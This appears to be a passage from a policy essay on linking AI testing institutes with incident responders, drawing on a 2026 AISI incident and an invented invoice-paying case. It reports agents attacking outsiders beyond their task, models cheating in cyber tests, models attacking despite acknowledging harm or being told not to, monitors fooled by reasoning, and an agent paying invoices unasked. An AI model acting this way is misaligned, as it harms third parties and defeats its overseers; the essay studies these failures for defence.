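The NTSB often takes a year or more to investigate a major accident, and the same type of aircraft will usually still be flying when it finishes. An AI developer may have replaced its model several times by then. An AI board would therefore have to publish early findings and concentrate on causes that can persist from one model to the next, such as poor monitoring or badly designed tests. The NTSB can also send its recommendations to the aviation regulator, but the United States has no equivalent regulator for AI models to receive the board's recommendations.

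The US government has tried something similar for cybersecurity. The Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022, brought together officials and industry experts to study major incidents. It could not compel anyone to give evidence, but in 2024 it published a blunt report that blamed a breach of government email on avoidable failures at Microsoft. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese hacks of telephone companies. An AI board would need legal protection against having its members dismissed during an investigation as much as the power to demand logs.

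## How testers and responders depend on each other

Investigators can work out exactly why an agent misbehaved, but their findings may prevent nothing if the people who test the next model never read them. Testers can just as easily discover a dangerous behavior before release that the response team first hears about months later, when someone reports an incident.

### What responders learn from tests

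On 1 December 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to reassess their cyber risk because of a test result. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* explains that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network for hacking tests, although AISI had planted no flaw in it. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability". It advised IT teams to expose fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours.

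Responders also need to know how long they have to prepare. In July 2026 AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at its cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap holds, an ability that reaches the public in a closed model in December could appear between April and July in a downloadable model, which nobody can recall. This estimate is rough because it comes from two models and one set of tasks, but a response team can use it to plan the year.

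Some tests check the safeguards that responders rely on. AISI's staff attack the monitors that developers use to watch their own agents. A responder who knows what a monitor tends to miss will be slower to trust it when it raises no alarm. In 2025 NIST's AI centre, then called CAISI, found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could, in some conditions, let an attacker control a user's session or impersonate the user. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, CAISI's trial attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI deployed repairs within one business day. CAISI already knew whom to contact at OpenAI, which must have helped.

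### What testers learn from incidents

Incidents regularly show testers situations that nobody had thought to try, and give them reason to recheck old tests. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR (2026) reported on 31 August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its evaluations. Anthropic, which had already found four incidents of its own, ran a much larger search in which a Claude model reviewed 9.2 million records flagged by a simpler scan. The search found the same four and no others as serious. This is reassuring, although an unrelated model would have been a better reviewer.

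Seven weeks after Australia's government revealed the breach of its Medicare portal, the country's cyber agency published *Securing AI testing environments*. The guidance, dated 12 November 2026, tells organisations that test AI agents to apply lessons from incidents to later tests. It also advises them to rehearse emergency shutdowns and give agents short-lived logins that staff can revoke quickly.

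To turn an incident into a test, someone has to guess which details mattered, build a harmless copy of the setting and decide what counts as a failure. They also have to vary the details, because otherwise a developer could train a model to behave well only in that one scenario.

### One finding, from test to incident and back

Suppose a government institute tests a new model before release by giving it 400 simulated office jobs. In 8 of them (2%), the model finishes early and starts the next step in the process without being asked. After matching invoices, for instance, it pays them. The testers notice that the model does this only once it has run out of work. A written instruction to do nothing but match invoices doesn't stop it, but a read-only login does.

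The testers send everything to the developer, who retrains the model. The rate falls to 2 in 400, and the developer releases it.

This finding would help a national response team know what behaviour to expect, what sign to look for and which safeguard to distrust. But the institute got early access by agreeing to keep the results confidential. By the time the model is on sale, the testers are busy with the next one, and nobody asks the developer for permission to share the finding. It would be better to agree before the test starts on what can be shared, for example a short warning that leaves out the model's name. Such agreements vary a good deal. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* describes a British defence think tank's study, which found no agreed vocabulary and no common framework for giving outside testers access to models.

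Suppose the institute does send a warning. It goes to the response team's general mailbox, which the duty officer checks for emergencies. The warning isn't an emergency, and nobody on the team is assigned to read test results. The vendor of the furniture importer's agent doesn't hear about the problem either, because the developer's release notes mention only "improved reliability in office tasks".

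Months later the importer reports its 31 payments. The duty officer files the case under "unauthorised payment, cause unknown". The institute had filed its finding under "exceeding task scope", so a search under one label doesn't bring up the other record. Each office could have avoided this by recording plain facts about the agent alongside its label.

The response team then wants to send the case to the institute. The importer's records contain suppliers' names and bank details, so somebody removes them, along with the times as a precaution. The times were the best clue, because they showed that the agent ran out of invoices at six on Friday evening and had nothing to do until Monday, whereas the institute's tests had lasted an hour and seldom left the model idle. With the times, the testers could build a new test that simulates a quiet weekend. The model might fail 12% of the time in that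 test, which would give the developer a new reason to retrain it.

The finding has to pass from the testers to the response team, from the team to firms, from a firm back to the team, from the team to the testers, and from the testers to the developer. If each of these five handovers works 80% of the time, all five succeed only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Making one handover perfect raises that to 41%, while raising all five to 95% brings it to 77%. It also helps to send the warning by a second route. If the institute sends it to a named person as well as a shared database, and each route works 80% of the time independently, at least one will work 96% of the time.

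### The AISI incident of 28 July 2026

AISI had a chance to learn from another organisation's incident shortly before its own. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) recounts that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. On the same day, AISI published its finding that models had cheated in all of its cyber tests. Four days later, agents in one of those tests began to act against outsiders. AISI had little time to react, and the cases differed, because OpenAI's agents had left a closed environment while AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. Still, AISI concedes that it had once judged this access an acceptable risk and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

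AISI was comparing a new simulated network with an existing one. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, after switching off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full ability. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious, an agent tried to trick the maintainer of a public software project into accepting harmful code.

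| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Mythos 5** | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| **Five other models** | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| **All seven** | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

A responder who received only the overall figure of 8% would worry too little about one of these models and perhaps too much about the rest. The zero is also weak evidence, because if AISI divided the 44 runs evenly, each of the five models had about nine, and a model with a failure rate of more than a quarter could still have nine clean runs.

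On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Within minutes, the team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity. They found the approach to the software project and declared a security incident. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. AISI also cut off its staff's access to the most capable models.

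Over the following hours and days, AISI scanned the records of all 122 runs with software and had experts analyse them by hand. It notified GitHub, which hosts the software project, and the two organisations removed what the agents had left behind and told the users whom the agents had contacted. AISI also contacted other affected parties. On 4 August, a week after the alert, it published an account of the incident and said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review.

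This was faster than the developers' notices to the Philadelphia police and Services Australia. AISI did less well at detection. The agents' actions began on 25 July, so some of them went unnoticed for up to three days, and the alarm that eventually went off was a general one, not designed to monitor tests. Outsiders also helped with containment. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who distrusted it opened it only on an isolated system. AISI found no resulting harm but admitted that several cases had come close to causing it.

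### What AISI changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised to make three changes before resuming them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that AISI had made all three changes with support from the NCSC and could resume most of its evaluation work. The rest was still on hold, about nine weeks after the incident.

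AISI promised fairly simple changes. Testers now have to justify giving an agent internet access each time, whereas cyber tests used to include it by default. Purpose-built monitoring runs during a test and can flag or block actions outside the task. AISI also reconsidered how it designs tests, assuming that a capable model may exceed its instructions. This includes checking that each task can be solved in the intended way, because in some of the July runs a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to believe that it couldn't.

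AISI also turned the incident into a test. By 28 September, two months after the alert, it had published a simulated trial of whether GPT-6 Astra would attack outsiders. On 23 October it released a longer study of the July behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes running eight recent models through 100 simulated scenarios in which a model gets a cybersecurity task and has an opportunity to attack people unconnected to it.

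The researchers also replayed the worst July run. They stopped the record just before the decisive step, edited the model's summary of its work so far, and let the model continue while another AI system simulated the outside world. The edits added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real person. When asked directly, Mythos 5 then usually said that an attack would harm somebody and was outside its task. But when left to continue the task, it attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples, a result compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 31%.

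Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked even though they acknowledged, when asked, that this would cause harm. The result depends partly on how the question was worded, since only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions when asked only whether the target was real. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised too often that the setting was simulated.

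Responders can use these findings in any incident with an agent. Asking an agent whether its plan is acceptable is a poor safeguard if the agent answers correctly and then does the opposite. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may also fail. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for believing its targets were imaginary, and Järviniemi and colleagues point out that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have accepted similar reasoning in one of the company's own incidents.

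AISI and Anthropic had to agree on how to share the records. A few researchers on each side could read everything, and a larger group could read versions without the sensitive details. The importer's response team could have kept the times in its records by using the same arrangement. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on the same day as AISI's study. Having both is useful because AISI had some reason to blame the model and Anthropic had some reason to blame the test. In late October, AISI was giving METR the records, and METR's review was still to come.

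### Should one body do both?

The first hour on 28 July is a good argument for combining testing and response. The people who could stop the agents already knew what the agents were supposed to be doing, while an outside team would have needed longer just to understand the records. AISI also had access that a response team would like to have, including versions of the models without their filters and the models' full written reasoning. Because it also employs people who build tests, it could turn the incident into a new test within two months. A country with only a few dozen people who understand these models may not want to split those people between two offices.

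However, AISI was responding to an accident on its own machines. If the importer called, AISI would have no logs to read and no login to revoke, and would have to ask the vendor for help like anyone else. Its quick response in that hour is weak evidence of how well a testing institute would handle other people's incidents.

A combined body would also have to investigate models it had tested. In the invented case, the institute saw the habit before the developer released the model with a failure rate of 0.5%. If the institute then led the inquiry into the 31 payments, it would be tempted to conclude that the importer had set up its agent badly. AISI has behaved better than this by publishing its own mistakes, including the faulty instructions and the outdated decision on internet access. But the study of 23 October is about the model's conduct, and AISI was still settling the scope of METR's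 review when it announced the review. The review would be most valuable if METR examined why AISI's agents still had open internet access after 21 July.

Responding to incidents can also take staff away from testing. Several AISI teams worked on the security changes while the riskiest tests were on hold. If an institute with 40 testers moved 15 of them to an incident for two months, it would lose 30 person-months of testing. If testing a new model takes five people a month, that is enough time to test six models, quite possibly just when developers are releasing them. A body responsible for both jobs would have to choose between them whenever a serious incident happened in the country, and it would usually put the incident first.

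Developers might also share less with a tester who doubles as a responder. AISI can already lose access for other reasons. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relays a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. A US official called this the policy for every new frontier model, so there is no sign that the July incident prompted it. By 12 October, according to the Cabinet Office, AISI was testing the latest generation after working with the developers and the US government. For up to three weeks, British responders therefore had to prepare for publicly available models that AISI had not yet tested.

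A developer's lawyers would have another reason to hold back if test results could be used as evidence in an incident inquiry. AISI seems to understand this. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute wants to contribute its expertise and isn't seeking to mandate requirements for developers. That position is sensible for a tester who depends on goodwill, but it would be awkward for a responder, who sometimes has to announce that a product is hurting people before the company is ready to agree.

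Security is a smaller worry. In March 2026, attackers stole a key from METR and used up a large amount of its credit for running public models. In May, METR caught attackers probing its systems and trying unsuccessfully to reach internal data. It treated both events as near-misses and spent more on security. A body that held both unfiltered models and details of unresolved incidents would be a more attractive target than a tester or a response team alone.

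It seems better to keep testing and incident response in separate bodies, with one exception. Every tester needs its own on-call staff who can stop a test, because nobody else can do it within an hour. An outside body should lead the inquiry afterwards.

### Separate bodies with a link

Britain comes closest to this arrangement. AISI's test result led to the NCSC's advice in December, and the NCSC helped AISI secure its tests after July. The weakness is that both belong to the same government, and ministers may dislike one criticising the other.

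The United States also separates testing from incident response, and NIST's AI centre, CISA and the NSA cooperated on the October guidance. But developers can report near-misses to any of the three, so each agency will see only part of the pattern unless they share reports. AISIRT's link to testers is looser, since it borrows specialists case by case. This takes few resources, but a borrowed specialist may know nothing about the model and may take the lessons with them when they leave.

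A small shared desk would probably work better than any of these alone. Two or three people from each body could sit together, read every test result and serious incident report, and decide who else needs them. Each side would then have a named person to send its findings to, which would have saved the finding in the invented example both times. The staff could return to their own organisations after a year, before they start to identify with the desk.

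Links between testers and responders are harder to build across countries. Testing institutes have an international network. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In July the network completed its first guide to best practice in testing. Incident information may not be shared as widely. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that Britain wants to use its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to learn more about how AI cyber incidents happen, and to limit information sharing abroad to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States).

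That would leave out Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. British testers could discuss methods with colleagues in Tokyo, but might be unable to send them the report of the incident that showed why a method had failed. The restriction has a purpose, because incident reports can reveal where a hospital or power company is vulnerable. The government could exempt versions that describe only the model's behaviour, which would be much less sensitive.

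### Dividing the money

Testing reduces the number of incidents and response reduces the damage from each, so the value of one depends on how much a country already has of the other. A toy calculation shows how this affects the budget. Suppose that AI incidents would cost a country £360 million a year if it did nothing. It has £10 million to spend, of which *t* million goes to testing and *r* million to response. Each kind of spending has diminishing returns, so that *t* million leaves 1/(1 + *t*) of the incidents and *r* million leaves 1/(1 + *r*) of the damage from each. The remaining loss, in millions of pounds, is

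360 ÷ [(1 + *t*)(1 + *r*)]

Responders cannot reduce some harms, such as the spread of instructions for a biological weapon. Suppose these harms would cost another £360 million a year without testing, and that only testing reduces this cost, to £360 million ÷ (1 + *t*).

| Testing | Response | Reversible loss left | Irreversible loss left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10m | £0m | £32.7m | £32.7m | £65.5m |
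| £8m | £2m | £13.3m | £40.0m | £53.3m |
| £5m | £5m | £10.0m | £60.0m | £70.0m |
| £2m | £8m | £13.3m | £120.0m | £133.3m |
| £0m | £10m | £32.7m | £360.0m | £392.7m |

If all the harm were reversible, an even split between testing and response would be best. If half the harm were irreversible, the best split in the table would give testing four-fifths of the money. Even then, response should get some money, because the first £2 million spent on it cuts the reversible loss by more than half. The curves are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The calculation also assumes that somebody acts on the test results, which the AI institutes cannot guarantee.

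A government can make some of its spending help both testers and responders by paying for things they both use. Good logs help a tester score a run and a responder reconstruct an incident. AISI has released Transect, an open-source tool that helps testers follow what an agent did and decide which parts to examine closely, and a response team could try it on the importer's logs. It would also make sense to keep an emergency reserve, so that a serious incident does not use up the money for testing the next model.

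After a year, the two bodies could use their own cases to adjust the funding split. For each serious incident, they would check whether testers had already seen the behaviour. If testers had seen it in 14 out of 20 cases, their knowledge wasn't reaching the responders, so any extra money should go to the shared desk and the responders. If they had seen it in only 3, the tests are missing too much, and the extra money should go to the testers.
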